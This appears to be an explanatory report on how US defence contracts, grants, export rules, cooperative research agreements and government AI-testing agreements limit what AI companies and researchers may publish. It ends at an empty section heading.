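Two of DARPA's AI programmes require participants to release their tools under a permissive open-source licence, according to *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a guide from Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. One of them, ML2P, studies how much energy machine learning models use. A contractor that is also bound by the disclosure clause shouldn't assume that the open-source requirement counts as approval. A commenter on the draft of the 2013 rule asked the Pentagon to exempt releases that another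 part of the contract requires, but the final rule still required the contracting officer's involvement. The contractor could avoid the conflict by having approval for the release written into the contract.

### Contracts that involve classified information

If a contract gives a company access to classified information, the company must also follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which is now a federal regulation (32 CFR Part 117). The manual requires contractors to obtain review and clearance before publicly disclosing any information pertaining to a classified contract, even if that information is unclassified.

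An unclassified paper about a classified contract can therefore fall under both the manual and the disclosure clause. The Pentagon's statement that the two never overlap is true only of classified material.

The contractor sends the paper to the office listed under public release on form DD 254, the contract's security classification specification. The same item repeats the ban on releasing information without approval. The form also sets out the level of clearance and the kinds of classified access that the work requires. Applicants may be able to see a draft before they bid, because the guidance lists a draft DD 254 among the ways a solicitation can set out the terms of access to classified information.

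Suppose a company tests an AI system on a classified network and wants to publish an unclassified paper on how it measured the system's reliability. It would send the draft to the office named on the DD 254, which would look for classified details and for facts that become revealing when combined. If the contract also contains the disclosure clause, the contracting officer must also approve the release in writing. One submission might satisfy both rules if the DD 254 routes requests through that officer, but the company should check that the reply covers both.

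A contractor can normally release some facts without review. Unless the agency objects, it can announce that it has won a classified contract and describe the subject in general terms, provided the subject isn't itself classified. It can usually also give the contract's value, unless the figure would reveal something sensitive, such as the scale of a secret research effort. This helps explain why companies can announce large defence deals and then publish almost nothing about the work.

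### Data clauses in civilian contracts

When an AI company works for a civilian agency, such as a health or transport department, the publication rules are usually in the contract's data clause. The standard clause is 52.227-14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general procurement rules. It gives the contractor the right to publish data that it first produced or specifically used in performing the contract. That right is subject to federal laws such as export controls, to restrictive markings on data the contractor received, and to any limit expressly set out elsewhere in the contract.

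A contractor that is free to publish its code may still need permission to license it. Under the standard clause, it can claim copyright in a journal article based on its contract work without asking. It needs the contracting officer's permission to claim copyright in most other material it first produces under the contract, including software, unless the contract contains an alternate version of the clause that gives permission in advance. Because open-source licences depend on copyright, the company could be free to post its evaluation code online but unable to attach a normal open-source licence until the officer agrees.

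FAR 52.227-17, the clause for "special works", bars the contractor from publishing or reusing data first produced under the contract without the contracting officer's written permission, unless the contract provides otherwise. Agencies use the clause mainly when they want material for their own use or have a specific need to limit its distribution. Typical examples are investigative reports and training materials for officials, but agencies can also use it for software that is sensitive to their mission.

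The choice of clause could matter a great deal for AI evaluations. Suppose an agency hires a company to test whether medical chatbots give dangerous advice. Under the standard clause, the company could normally publish its test questions and results. Under the special works clause, it would need permission to publish either one or to reuse the questions for another client.

Defence contracts normally use the Pentagon's own data-rights clauses. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists a revised version of those rules dated 21 January 2026. Data-rights clauses mostly determine who owns the work and what the government may do with it, so they don't override the disclosure clause. A contractor that owns all of its code can therefore still need approval to show it to anyone.

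### Other transactions and the frontier AI agreements

None of these standard clauses automatically applies to an other transaction agreement, because Congress authorized these agreements separately from procurement contracts, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. If the agreement has no publication clause, the company has no contractual duty to ask before it publishes, but classification rules and export laws still apply.

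Researchers may not know which type of award they would receive when they apply. An April 2026 solicitation listed procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions for research as possible awards (DARPA, 2026). Two successful applicants with similar projects could receive different publication terms, so each would need to discuss publication again once it knew its award type.

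Negotiators can also copy the standard clause. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* (March 2026), an attachment on the defence manufacturer's website, reproduces the disclosure clause almost word for word, but replaces "contract" with "agreement" and gives approval power to an "Agreement Officer". The term "Agreement Officer" suggests an other transaction, although the attachment doesn't identify the type of agreement. The attachment keeps the 10-business-day notice, the fundamental research exception and the flow-down to subcontractors. It also requires compliance with 32 CFR Part 117 where the work involves classified information. A company that chose an other transaction to avoid procurement rules could therefore end up with the same publication controls.

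DARPA has a model agreement for small research projects under its other transaction authority. An AI-generated summary on Sweetspot (2025), a service for finding government contracts, lists "public release protocols" among the agreement's terms. The summary doesn't specify whether the company has to get approval or only give notice.

The best-known AI agreements are harder to assess because their full texts don't appear to be public. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype other transaction agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The announcements described the work's purpose, developing advanced AI for national security tasks, but not the publication terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the four companies accepted the disclosure clause, negotiated a narrower one or kept the right to publish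 freely.

In early 2026 OpenAI published excerpts from a further agreement, which covered the use of its models on classified networks. The excerpts dealt with military use of the models, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, but didn't address publication. If OpenAI's staff have access to classified information under that agreement, the public release rule in Part 117 probably applies to what they write about the work, even if it is unclassified.

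All four companies have kept publishing research about their general-purpose models since they signed the 2025 agreements, so they probably did not accept terms that require approval for all of it. But their publications show little about the terms for the defence work itself. A company could publish a long safety report on a commercial model without permission and still need approval for one paragraph on how a military customer's version performed.

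## What publication limits come with research grants and university awards?

A researcher with an ordinary US science grant can publish without asking the funding agency, whereas a defence contractor may need written approval for a blog post. Most of the grantee's duties begin once a paper is out. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, expects researchers to submit significant findings for publication promptly. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), which cover new grants from 31 July 2026, require grantees to acknowledge NSF's support and give the agency a copy of each publication promptly after it appears.

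NSF grantees must also deposit their peer-reviewed papers in a public repository, where anyone can download them from the day of publication unless the project's data plan justifies an exception. The requirement covers journal articles and papers in refereed conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work. Authors could previously wait 12 months, but NSF ended that delay for awards issued from 22 January 2026, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*.

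Companies can also receive NSF grants on these terms. The terms don't cover awards under SBIR and STTR, the two federal programmes for small-business research, so an AI start-up with one of those awards is subject to that programme's own conditions. Cooperative agreements and individual fellowships also have separate terms.

NSF can still restrict publication under a particular grant, because special conditions in the award notice override the general ones. A lead researcher who is concerned that some results might need classification should promptly tell their NSF programme officer. The grant condition doesn't expressly require them to hold the paper back in the meantime, but the classification order's duty to protect such information still applies.

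The terms may change again. In June 2026, R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* reported that NSF was replacing its main policy guide and that the White House budget office had proposed a comprehensive revision of the rules for all federal grants.

### Defence Department grants

The Pentagon's grants can be much more open than its contracts. The Office of Naval Research's *ONR Addendum to the DoD R&D General Terms and Conditions* (2025) describes its awards as intended for unclassified, publicly releasable research, and encourages grantees to publish in professional journals. Grantees have to tell the Navy about each paper, but only when they submit it for publication. For example, a team submitting a paper on robot navigation would send its technical contact the title, the abstract and the journal's name at the same time, and wouldn't have to wait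 for a reply.

Grantees must still follow the rules for handling project information if it turns out to be export controlled or otherwise protected by law. The Navy can also put security terms in the "Special Requirements" of an individual award, so researchers who have read only the general terms can't be sure they are free to publish. A university must pass the same duties down to any company that joins its project as a subrecipient.

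### How a publication restriction brings in export rules

A university that accepts a publication restriction can lose the fundamental research exclusion from US export rules, because the exclusion depends on its freedom to publish. The exclusion usually spares universities from needing a licence to share their research with foreign students. Without it, a university may need one before a professor shows controlled technology to a foreign student who isn't a permanent resident. The law treats this as an export to the student's country, known as a deemed export, even when it happens inside the US.

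For most civilian and dual-use technology, the relevant rule is 15 CFR 734.8, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It excludes from BIS's export controls technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers count as intending to publish only to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction.

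Some reviews don't affect the exclusion. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, or check that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Government scientists can also go through their own agency's review. But research loses the exclusion while a government sponsor can review a paper and withhold permission to publish it. The same applies if the sponsor bars foreign researchers from the project. A general reminder that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, doesn't remove the exclusion.

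The results qualify as fundamental research again once the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them. That helps with the finished paper but does little for a foreign student who needed to see the unpublished results a year earlier to work on the project.

The State Department's arms regulations, which cover military technology, have a narrower exclusion than the Commerce Department's. As quoted in the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a 2004 report by two university associations, the State exclusion covers fundamental research at accredited American universities and no longer applies if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results. The Commerce exclusion isn't limited to universities, so an AI company can use it for research it intends to publish. If the company decides to keep the results proprietary, they become subject to the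 Commerce rules.

When research loses the exclusion, whether a conversation in the laboratory needs a licence depends on the technology and on the nationality of the person receiving it. Sharing a general method for training neural networks might need no licence for most students, while sharing a method for designing a military sensor might need one for nearly all of them.

### What this can do to a doctoral thesis

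Suppose a doctoral student uses machine learning to improve a sonar design, and the Commerce Department controls exports of that technology to some countries. If an unrestricted NSF grant funds the work and the student plans to publish it, the results fall outside the Commerce rules. The student can discuss them with foreign colleagues in the laboratory and send a draft chapter to an examiner in another country.

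Now suppose the money comes through a defence company whose subcontract contains the Pentagon's disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, and nobody has determined that the project is fundamental research. The student then needs written approval before showing the results to the outside examiner or defending the thesis in public. The project also loses its exclusion from export controls, so the supervisor may need a licence before showing the unpublished design to a foreign student in the same laboratory. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covered a similar case. An author whose doctoral research wasn't fundamental needed a licence or a licence exception before sending a copy of the thesis abroad.

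If the contracting officer eventually approves the whole thesis without conditions, the student can publish it and the exclusion applies again. But by then the supervisor may already have kept foreign students off the project. According to the AAU/COGR Task Force, a licence could take from a few weeks to years.

### What universities refuse to sign

Most universities let research sponsors delay a paper briefly but not veto it. In the early 2000s, GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* asked institutions when they allowed sponsors to delay publication. Of the 160 that answered, 94.4% allowed a delay for the sponsor to check for proprietary information, and 91.9% allowed one for an intellectual property review.

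In a 2002 report, a faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained why the university refuses restrictive terms on campus. The committee argued that MIT needs an open intellectual environment to do its work, and that indiscriminate limits on exchanging ideas would eventually harm the country too. MIT runs a large defence laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory, but keeps its classified work off campus.

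Stanford University's policy permits some delays in joint publications, but only if the Stanford researcher is assured they can publish without restriction afterwards. A company might therefore get 60 days to check a joint AI paper for its trade secrets, but it couldn't reserve the right to stop the paper because the results embarrassed it.

Universities differ somewhat on which publication restrictions they accept. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* advises staff that limited reviews for patents or a sponsor's proprietary information may be acceptable, while broader approval rights may affect how export rules treat the work. The University of California Academic Council's *Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (2004) opposed making any unit of the university refuse an award because of its funding source. On that view, a university can reject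 a Pentagon contract because it includes a publication veto, but not because the Pentagon is the sponsor.

### The surveys of "troublesome clauses"

In 2001, universities began to complain about a rise in restrictive terms. Duke University had been used to about one government contract a year that required prepublication review of fundamental research, according to Brickley's *Contract conflicts*. To get beyond anecdotes, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research institutions on federal funding rules, asked 20 universities to record each restriction they encountered over about six months from August 2003.

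The universities submitted 180 reports. After removing classified contracts, privately funded work and other cases outside its remit, the task force analysed 138. This is how those negotiations stood in February 2004:

| Type of restriction | Accepted as written | Renegotiated | Award rejected | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon disclosure clause | 18 | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Other publication limits | 11 | 27 | 6 | 7 |
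| Limits on foreign researchers | 9 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 15 | 23 |

The universities had therefore negotiated different wording in just over half of the settled cases. Acceptance of the disclosure clause was less widespread than the table suggests, because two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 cases. Nineteen of the 20 universities had a formal policy against publication restrictions, but some made exceptions. Those that did said they had accepted the clause reluctantly, after judging that the research was worth doing and that the clause probably wouldn't harm students or staff on that project.

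More of these terms came from companies than from the government. Of the 47 disclosure clauses, 31 reached the universities through subcontracts from industry. The task force wanted federal agencies to tell companies that they didn't have to pass such terms down to universities doing basic research.

Renegotiation took more than a month in 55 of the 74 cases for which universities gave timings. In one dispute over a multimillion-dollar subcontract, a university spent seven months getting the disclosure clause changed. The Pentagon then told the company that no foreign researchers could work on the project, although both sides thought they had settled that issue months before. By the time of the report, the university seemed increasingly likely to turn the money down.

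AAU and COGR surveyed the same 20 universities again in the second half of 2007. Their *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) counted 180 restrictions, up from 138, and universities rejected 16 awards. But publication restrictions fell from 105, in the first survey's count by sponsor, to 91. The overall increase came mostly from clauses about export controls and other limits on access, and COGR and AAU acknowledged that universities might also have become better at spotting and recording such terms.

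More worryingly, restrictions had spread from contracts to grants. The first survey had found them almost entirely in contracts, but the second found them in eight grants and seven cooperative agreements. One grant gave the government up to 60 days to review a manuscript and submit objections. The government couldn't block publication, but many universities feared that they would have to comply with objections to protect their future funding. Another grant, from the State Department, included a confidentiality clause almost identical to one a court had struck down in *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), and the university negotiated a change.

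A university could also face a new restriction after work had begun. One university had been working for a year under a subcontract from a DARPA-funded company when the company notified it that DARPA now wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. The subcontract contained no such requirement, and the university and another subcontractor protested that their part of the work was fundamental research. The dispute was still unresolved when the survey appeared.

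AAU (2008) reported that the surveys' findings had helped prompt the Pentagon's June 2008 memorandum on keeping fundamental research open. The surveys are a poor guide to present conditions because the Pentagon has since added the fundamental research exception to its disclosure clause, and because they counted restrictions without showing what share of all awards contained one. They still show that a university can often get a publication clause changed if it objects before signing and can accept a delay.

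### Biology grants and AI models

The US government's 2024 policy on research that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen applies mainly to laboratory work with biological agents and toxins. For the laboratory work it covers, an institution must agree on a plan with the funding agency to reduce the risks, and the plan can cover how the researchers will communicate their results. The policy encourages institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models directly enabling the design of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but doesn't require them to.

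President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy. The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible. Violators could be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order doesn't create a general duty to submit AI papers for approval.

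Grant terms have been slow to change, and NSF's July 2026 conditions still cite the older federal policies of 2014 and 2017. NSF says it won't fund gain-of-function research on the agents those policies cover. In the rare cases where it funds work with enhanced pandemic pathogens, it adds special conditions and must approve a risk-reduction plan. A team that trains a protein-design model on public data would probably not be subject to any of these conditions. If the same team used the model to alter a listed virus and tested the result in a laboratory, it would first need to settle with its institution and NSF whether the work could go ahead, and then how to publish it.

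### Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also pays outside researchers, including through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. American grant terms don't govern this money, so whether researchers must notify the institute or accept a review before publishing depends on the grant agreement. The agreement's confidentiality clause can matter as much as its publication clause. If the institute or a partner company lends the project an unreleased model, a promise to keep the model's details secret could delay a paper even if the grant otherwise leaves publication to the researcher.

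Accepting a publication review would probably matter less under export law in Britain than in the United States. British export law also exempts basic scientific research, but its definition depends on whether the work mainly seeks new knowledge or has a specific practical aim, so a publication clause wouldn't remove the exemption by itself.

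## What do cooperative research agreements say about publishing results?

An AI company that does joint research with a federal laboratory usually signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The law that authorizes these agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, doesn't require the company to get its papers approved. Its confidentiality rules mostly protect the company, by limiting what the government may disclose.

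### What the statute protects

Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory and its partner may both contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner may contribute money. For example, the laboratory might offer supercomputer time and two physicists, while an AI company supplies a model, several engineers and $500,000.

The laboratory may then hold information that the company's competitors would want. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so Congress prohibited the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from its partner, though the company may still publish its own information.

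For up to five years, the government may protect results that the laboratory helps to create if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the company. This protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The five years run from when the information is developed, so protection for a method devised in March 2026 could last until March 2031, and protection for an improvement made two years later could last until 2033. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the total to 30 years if the information could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

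This protection depends on whether the information is commercial. A laboratory could use it to withhold a cheaper way to train models, but would struggle to withhold under it a finding that officials merely considered dangerous or embarrassing. Officials would need another legal basis for that, such as classification.

Protection can still limit what the company publishes, because both partners usually promise to keep protected results confidential. The company may want this promise at first, since it stops the laboratory's scientists from presenting a new method at a conference before the company can sell it. If the company later decides that publishing would bring it more customers, the laboratory's share of the results may still be protected. The statute sets no penalty for a partner that publishes too early, so the laboratory would have to rely on the agreement.

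### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, used CRADAs to set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it announced in 2023. By NIST's count, the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Each member signs an agreement with NIST, and the December 2023 template restricts publication more than the statute does.

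Under clause 4.5 of the template, members may not disclose results outside the consortium until NIST has published the collective results. Before NIST publishes, members get 30 days to check its draft for their proprietary information. A member may publish its own results only after NIST does.

Suppose a start-up in the consortium finishes measuring in January how often AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and wants to submit a paper in February. Under clause 4.5, it would have to wait while NIST gathered the other members' results, wrote a draft, gave everyone 30 days to check it and published the final version. The start-up might miss several conferences, even if its paper contained nothing sensitive and no other member objected.

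Clause 4.5 makes members wait for NIST to publish first, and the 30-day check protects members from accidental disclosure by NIST. The Pentagon's disclosure clause instead requires a contracting officer to approve each release. Joint publication also has scientific advantages, because members can compare their results before any of them announces a conclusion.

The wait might also end a university's exclusion from export controls, because waiting for a government agency to publish its own report doesn't clearly count as one of the brief reviews that the Commerce Department allows. A university that plans to involve foreign students should settle this before it contributes controlled technology.

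Clause 4.6 of the consortium template leaves the testing of specific models that raise national security concerns to separate agreements, so a developer can't use the template to work out what it may publish about government tests of its unreleased model.

### If NIST never publishes

Under clause 4.5, a member must wait to publish its results until NIST publishes, however long that takes. If NIST abandons a project or leaves a draft unfinished, the member could be unable to publish indefinitely unless its signed agreement sets a deadline or NIST agrees to let it publish.

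This could plausibly happen. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether NIST was about to publish a set of results or had dropped the work, though this doesn't prove that any member had a finished paper it couldn't release.

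The risk probably varies between projects. One of the consortium's current groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST intends to submit to private standards bodies. NIST has to share those drafts for the project to succeed. NIST has less reason to publish everything from the group on chemical and biological security, where a detailed test might help someone misuse a model.

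The template lets a member leave on 30 days' notice, but the member might still have to wait before publishing results it had already produced. It could argue that this duty applied only while it belonged to the consortium. NIST could reply that the rule would be almost useless if anyone could avoid it by giving a month's notice. A court would have to decide what the parties intended, and the member would have to protect other members' trade secrets whichever side won.

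A new member could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for a date after which it may publish even if NIST has not. NIST may be reluctant to agree, because it would have to manage different terms for different members. The member could also keep work it wants to publish quickly outside the consortium's projects and contribute it after publication.

### How the consortium's terms changed

The Trump administration first changed the consortium's research topics. In March 2025, NIST gave members a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report. The new agreement asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and no longer mentioned developing tools to label synthetic content. The reported changes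 didn't include a new rule on publishing.

In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It said in its press release that existing members had to sign an amendment, but wrote in the formal notice only that it might ask them to (NIST, 2026). By late July, it had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements.

The amendment restricts what members may say about the consortium itself. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly use only a set statement that they are collaborating with NIST on AI measurement, that NIST doesn't endorse products and that the Federal Register has more information. NIST warned that it would "take appropriate action" against members who went further. Members may repost NIST's announcements on social media, but they must send drafts of opinion articles to the consortium's staff, who arrange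 for the public affairs office to review and clear them.

Read literally, the set statement would prevent a member from posting that it had joined a particular task group or found the meetings useful. Members would also find it hard to criticise the consortium publicly unless NIST cleared the criticism or a whistleblower law protected it. A rule against claiming endorsement would restrict much less speech and still address NIST's legitimate concern that companies may try to use membership as an official endorsement.

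The rule on opinion articles is less clear because the FAQs refer to an "external piece" without specifying its subject. The phrase most naturally means articles about the consortium or its work, since requiring a large technology company to submit every article it publishes about AI would be extraordinary. The FAQs are also only guidance, so a member that disagrees with NIST would need to check the agreement it signed.

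A paper on hidden instructions in web pages might comply with the limit on public statements because it never mentions the consortium, but still contain results covered by clause 4.5. Outsiders can't tell from the FAQs whether the amendment kept that clause, changed it or added a deadline. A member therefore has to read the original agreement and the amendment together.

Applicants may not be able to make this comparison in advance. On its application page, updated in October 2026, NIST promised to provide a template to "qualifying applicants". NIST also tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, because it won't treat anything in them as proprietary. A company that describes an unreleased model in its letter can't count on the confidentiality it would have as a member.

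NIST may also set up separate groups for national security research. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, NIST alone will decide who joins them, and members will face extra security requirements. NIST planned to set the requirements for classified work after the consortium's launch. An organisation that joins the consortium now can't assume its ordinary terms will apply if it later enters one of these groups.

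### The Energy Department's model agreement

The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories that run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Contractors operate most of these laboratories, so an AI company normally signs its CRADA with the contractor. The department's order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016, last revised in 2024) includes a model agreement that gives partners more freedom to publish than the consortium template does.

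Each side must show the other its papers before publication, and the other side has 30 days to send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party". The term in the model agreement is "pre-publication review", but this review is much weaker than the one the CIA required of Frank Snepp, because neither side needs the other's permission to publish. For example, if an AI company and a laboratory develop a model that forecasts power grid failures, the company can consider the laboratory's objections and publish anyway.

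The more serious limit applies to information that a party marks as protected. Each party can mark qualifying results that its own employees produced, but needs the other's agreement to mark results from the other's employees. For example, if the laboratory marks a forecasting method that its own scientists devised, the company has to keep the method confidential for an agreed period of up to five years. The company can also mark its own results and require the laboratory to keep them confidential, which could delay a paper by government-funded scientists.

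One exception in the model agreement is ambiguous. It permits disclosure of protected results "as provided in" the article on reports and publications, which contains both the 30-day review and the reports that the parties owe the department. A company could argue that it may publish the laboratory's marked results after completing the review. The laboratory could reply that the exception covers only the official reports, since marking results would otherwise achieve little. The company can avoid the dispute by getting the laboratory to agree in advance, which the model agreement lists as a separate exception.

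The partners can't keep the whole project secret. They must give the department an abstract suitable for public release when they sign, and a final report when the work ends. Outsiders can therefore learn that an AI company is working with a laboratory on grid failures, even if the partners protect the forecasting method.

In the Department of Energy's *Model Short Form CRADA* (2016), which is for projects worth up to $2 million, the parties declare that they will create no software. An AI project would probably need to change that text, and the model includes an optional paragraph for software. If the parties use it, a company that claims copyright in software it writes under the agreement must give the department the source code. The government can use and adapt the software, but it can't distribute copies to the public until the company abandons the software or stops selling it. A company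 that wants to keep its code secret might worry more about this than about any limit on its papers.

The short form has no general duty to exchange drafts before publication, but it does protect marked information. It is also clearer than the consortium template about what happens when a partner leaves, because confidentiality duties meant to outlast the project also survive early termination. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), the February version used by the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, has the same rule. Either side can end that agreement with 30 days' notice, but a company that did so still couldn't publish the laboratory's protected results a month later. The confidentiality duty ends sooner if the information becomes public through no fault of either party, or if employees who never had access to it develop it independently.

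In August 2026, the Department of Energy replaced the order that contained these model agreements. The new order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), moves the agreements to a separate guide and lets laboratories approve more low-risk projects themselves. Contracts that already include the old order's requirements keep them until someone changes the contract, so a company can't assume that every laboratory switched to new terms in August.

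The new order also implements the statute's 30-year option. A laboratory and its partner can ask for longer protection if they explain in writing why the information might need it to reach the market. Officials may consider how mature the technology is, how long development will take and whether it affects national security. Longer protection would be much easier to justify for an AI system that controls a new type of nuclear reactor, which might take decades to build, than for a chatbot improvement that a company could sell within months.

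### The Genesis Mission and OpenMined

AI companies may encounter these terms more often through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. The executive order that created it listed cooperative research among the ways to involve outside partners. A company that joins through a CRADA would get the statute's trade-secret protection, but its right to publish would depend on its agreement. A company that only rents computing time or sells software to the department would sign a different kind of agreement, so the model CRADA isn't a reliable guide to its publication terms.

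Some AI research is meant to reduce the conflict between secrecy and publication. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US testing centre was then called, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential.

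For example, an evaluator might run secret test questions on a company's private model without either side seeing the other's material. They could then publish the score without exposing the questions or the model. This would remove one common reason for delaying a paper, but a company might still object to a bad score, and officials might still worry about one that revealed a dangerous ability.

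NIST's announcement describes the purpose of the OpenMined agreement but not its publication terms. The partners may have little reason to use the statute's five-year protection for joint results, because OpenMined makes open-source software and NIST wants the research to inform voluntary standards for the whole industry.

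## Do AI safety institute testing agreements restrict what developers publish?

Outsiders can't tell whether the American agreements restrict what developers publish. Five AI developers have agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release, but neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any of the agreements. The official announcements describe the testing but don't mention whether a developer needs permission to write about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of weaknesses that government testers found, so neither company was completely banned from publishing such findings at the time. They may still have had to give notice, wait for approval or leave out some findings.

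### The American agreements since 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as the testing centre was then called, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement doesn't mention confidentiality or who could publish the results.

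An agreement called a "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be enforceable in court. Governments often use these memoranda to state their intentions without binding anyone, but the parties can include binding promises or sign a separate nondisclosure agreement. The government could sue a company that broke a binding confidentiality clause. If the memorandum isn't binding, a company that published against the institute's wishes would mainly risk its relationship with the testers.

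The 2024 terms no longer apply in their original form. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs". Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said when the terms changed or how. The 2024 memoranda, even if they became public, would therefore not show what the two companies may publish now.

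The legal type of the five developers' agreements is also unclear. NIST called its March 2026 agreement with OpenMined a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but it didn't use that term when it announced the developers' agreements. Even if they are CRADAs, the companies' right to publish depends on wording that outsiders can't see, and NIST's consortium template doesn't cover this kind of testing.

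By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Detailed accounts of only a few are public. This is weak evidence of a ban on publishing, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about unreleased models and may see little point in describing routine tests.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a developer's agreement requires the centre's consent to publish, the officials who sign that consent may no longer be the only ones who decide whether to give it.

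### Which kinds of testing could create a duty of secrecy

When a developer gives the government a model before release, it is sharing its own information, which doesn't limit what it may later publish. The legal duty to protect trade secrets falls mostly on officials. If CAISI tests a coding model in March and the company launches it in May, the company can describe the model at launch just as it would have without the test.

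The company might be less free to describe the test itself. CAISI's evaluators may have written the questions, calculated the scores and commented on the results, and an agreement could require the company to show CAISI any description of that work before publishing it. CAISI would have a fair reason to want this, because a company could otherwise present a narrow test of hacking ability as a government finding that its model is safe.

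**Models with reduced safeguards.** Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer made the unprotected version and can run the same tests itself, so handing over a copy creates no duty of secrecy. But the results can be more dangerous to publish than those from a model with its safeguards in place. For example, a transcript in which an unprotected model explains how to make a toxin could help a poisoner, so both sides have a reason to keep it private even if no agreement requires it.

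CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from across the government give feedback on national security risks. NIST wrote that evaluators from other agencies may also take part in the tests. Their presence alone doesn't restrict what the developer publishes. A weapons expert, for example, can ask a model questions from a public textbook without sharing anything secret.

The position changes if the expert uses restricted knowledge. Suppose a defence analyst bases test questions on a classified report about attacks on power stations. The questions may then be classified, and any of the developer's staff who saw them would have to protect them. CAISI probably couldn't release the questions on its own, because the information came from another agency. A developer that wanted to publish its model's score on those questions might therefore need permission from that agency, even though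 the agency isn't a party to the testing agreement.

Testing in classified environments is the most likely source of a secrecy duty, which doesn't depend on any publication clause. An official may be able to classify the results because the government produced them, though the company still owns its original weights. Any cleared employees who learn the results must then protect them.

A developer could be allowed to release a model but not to explain what the government found in it. For example, if a classified test showed that a model gave useful help with an attack on a water plant, the developer might retrain it and want to write that it had strengthened the model against attacks on water systems. Even that statement could reveal the finding, so the cleared employees would have to ask before the company published it.

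A company can reduce this problem by keeping its staff out of the classified part of the test. Officials might then tell it only that the model needs stronger protection in a broad area, such as chemistry. The company could repeat an unclassified warning unless its agreement prohibited doing so, but it would have little to report and might not know what to fix.

NIST wrote that the agreements "support" classified testing. It didn't say how many of the 40 evaluations involved it, so classification could affect a large or very small share of the results.

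### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

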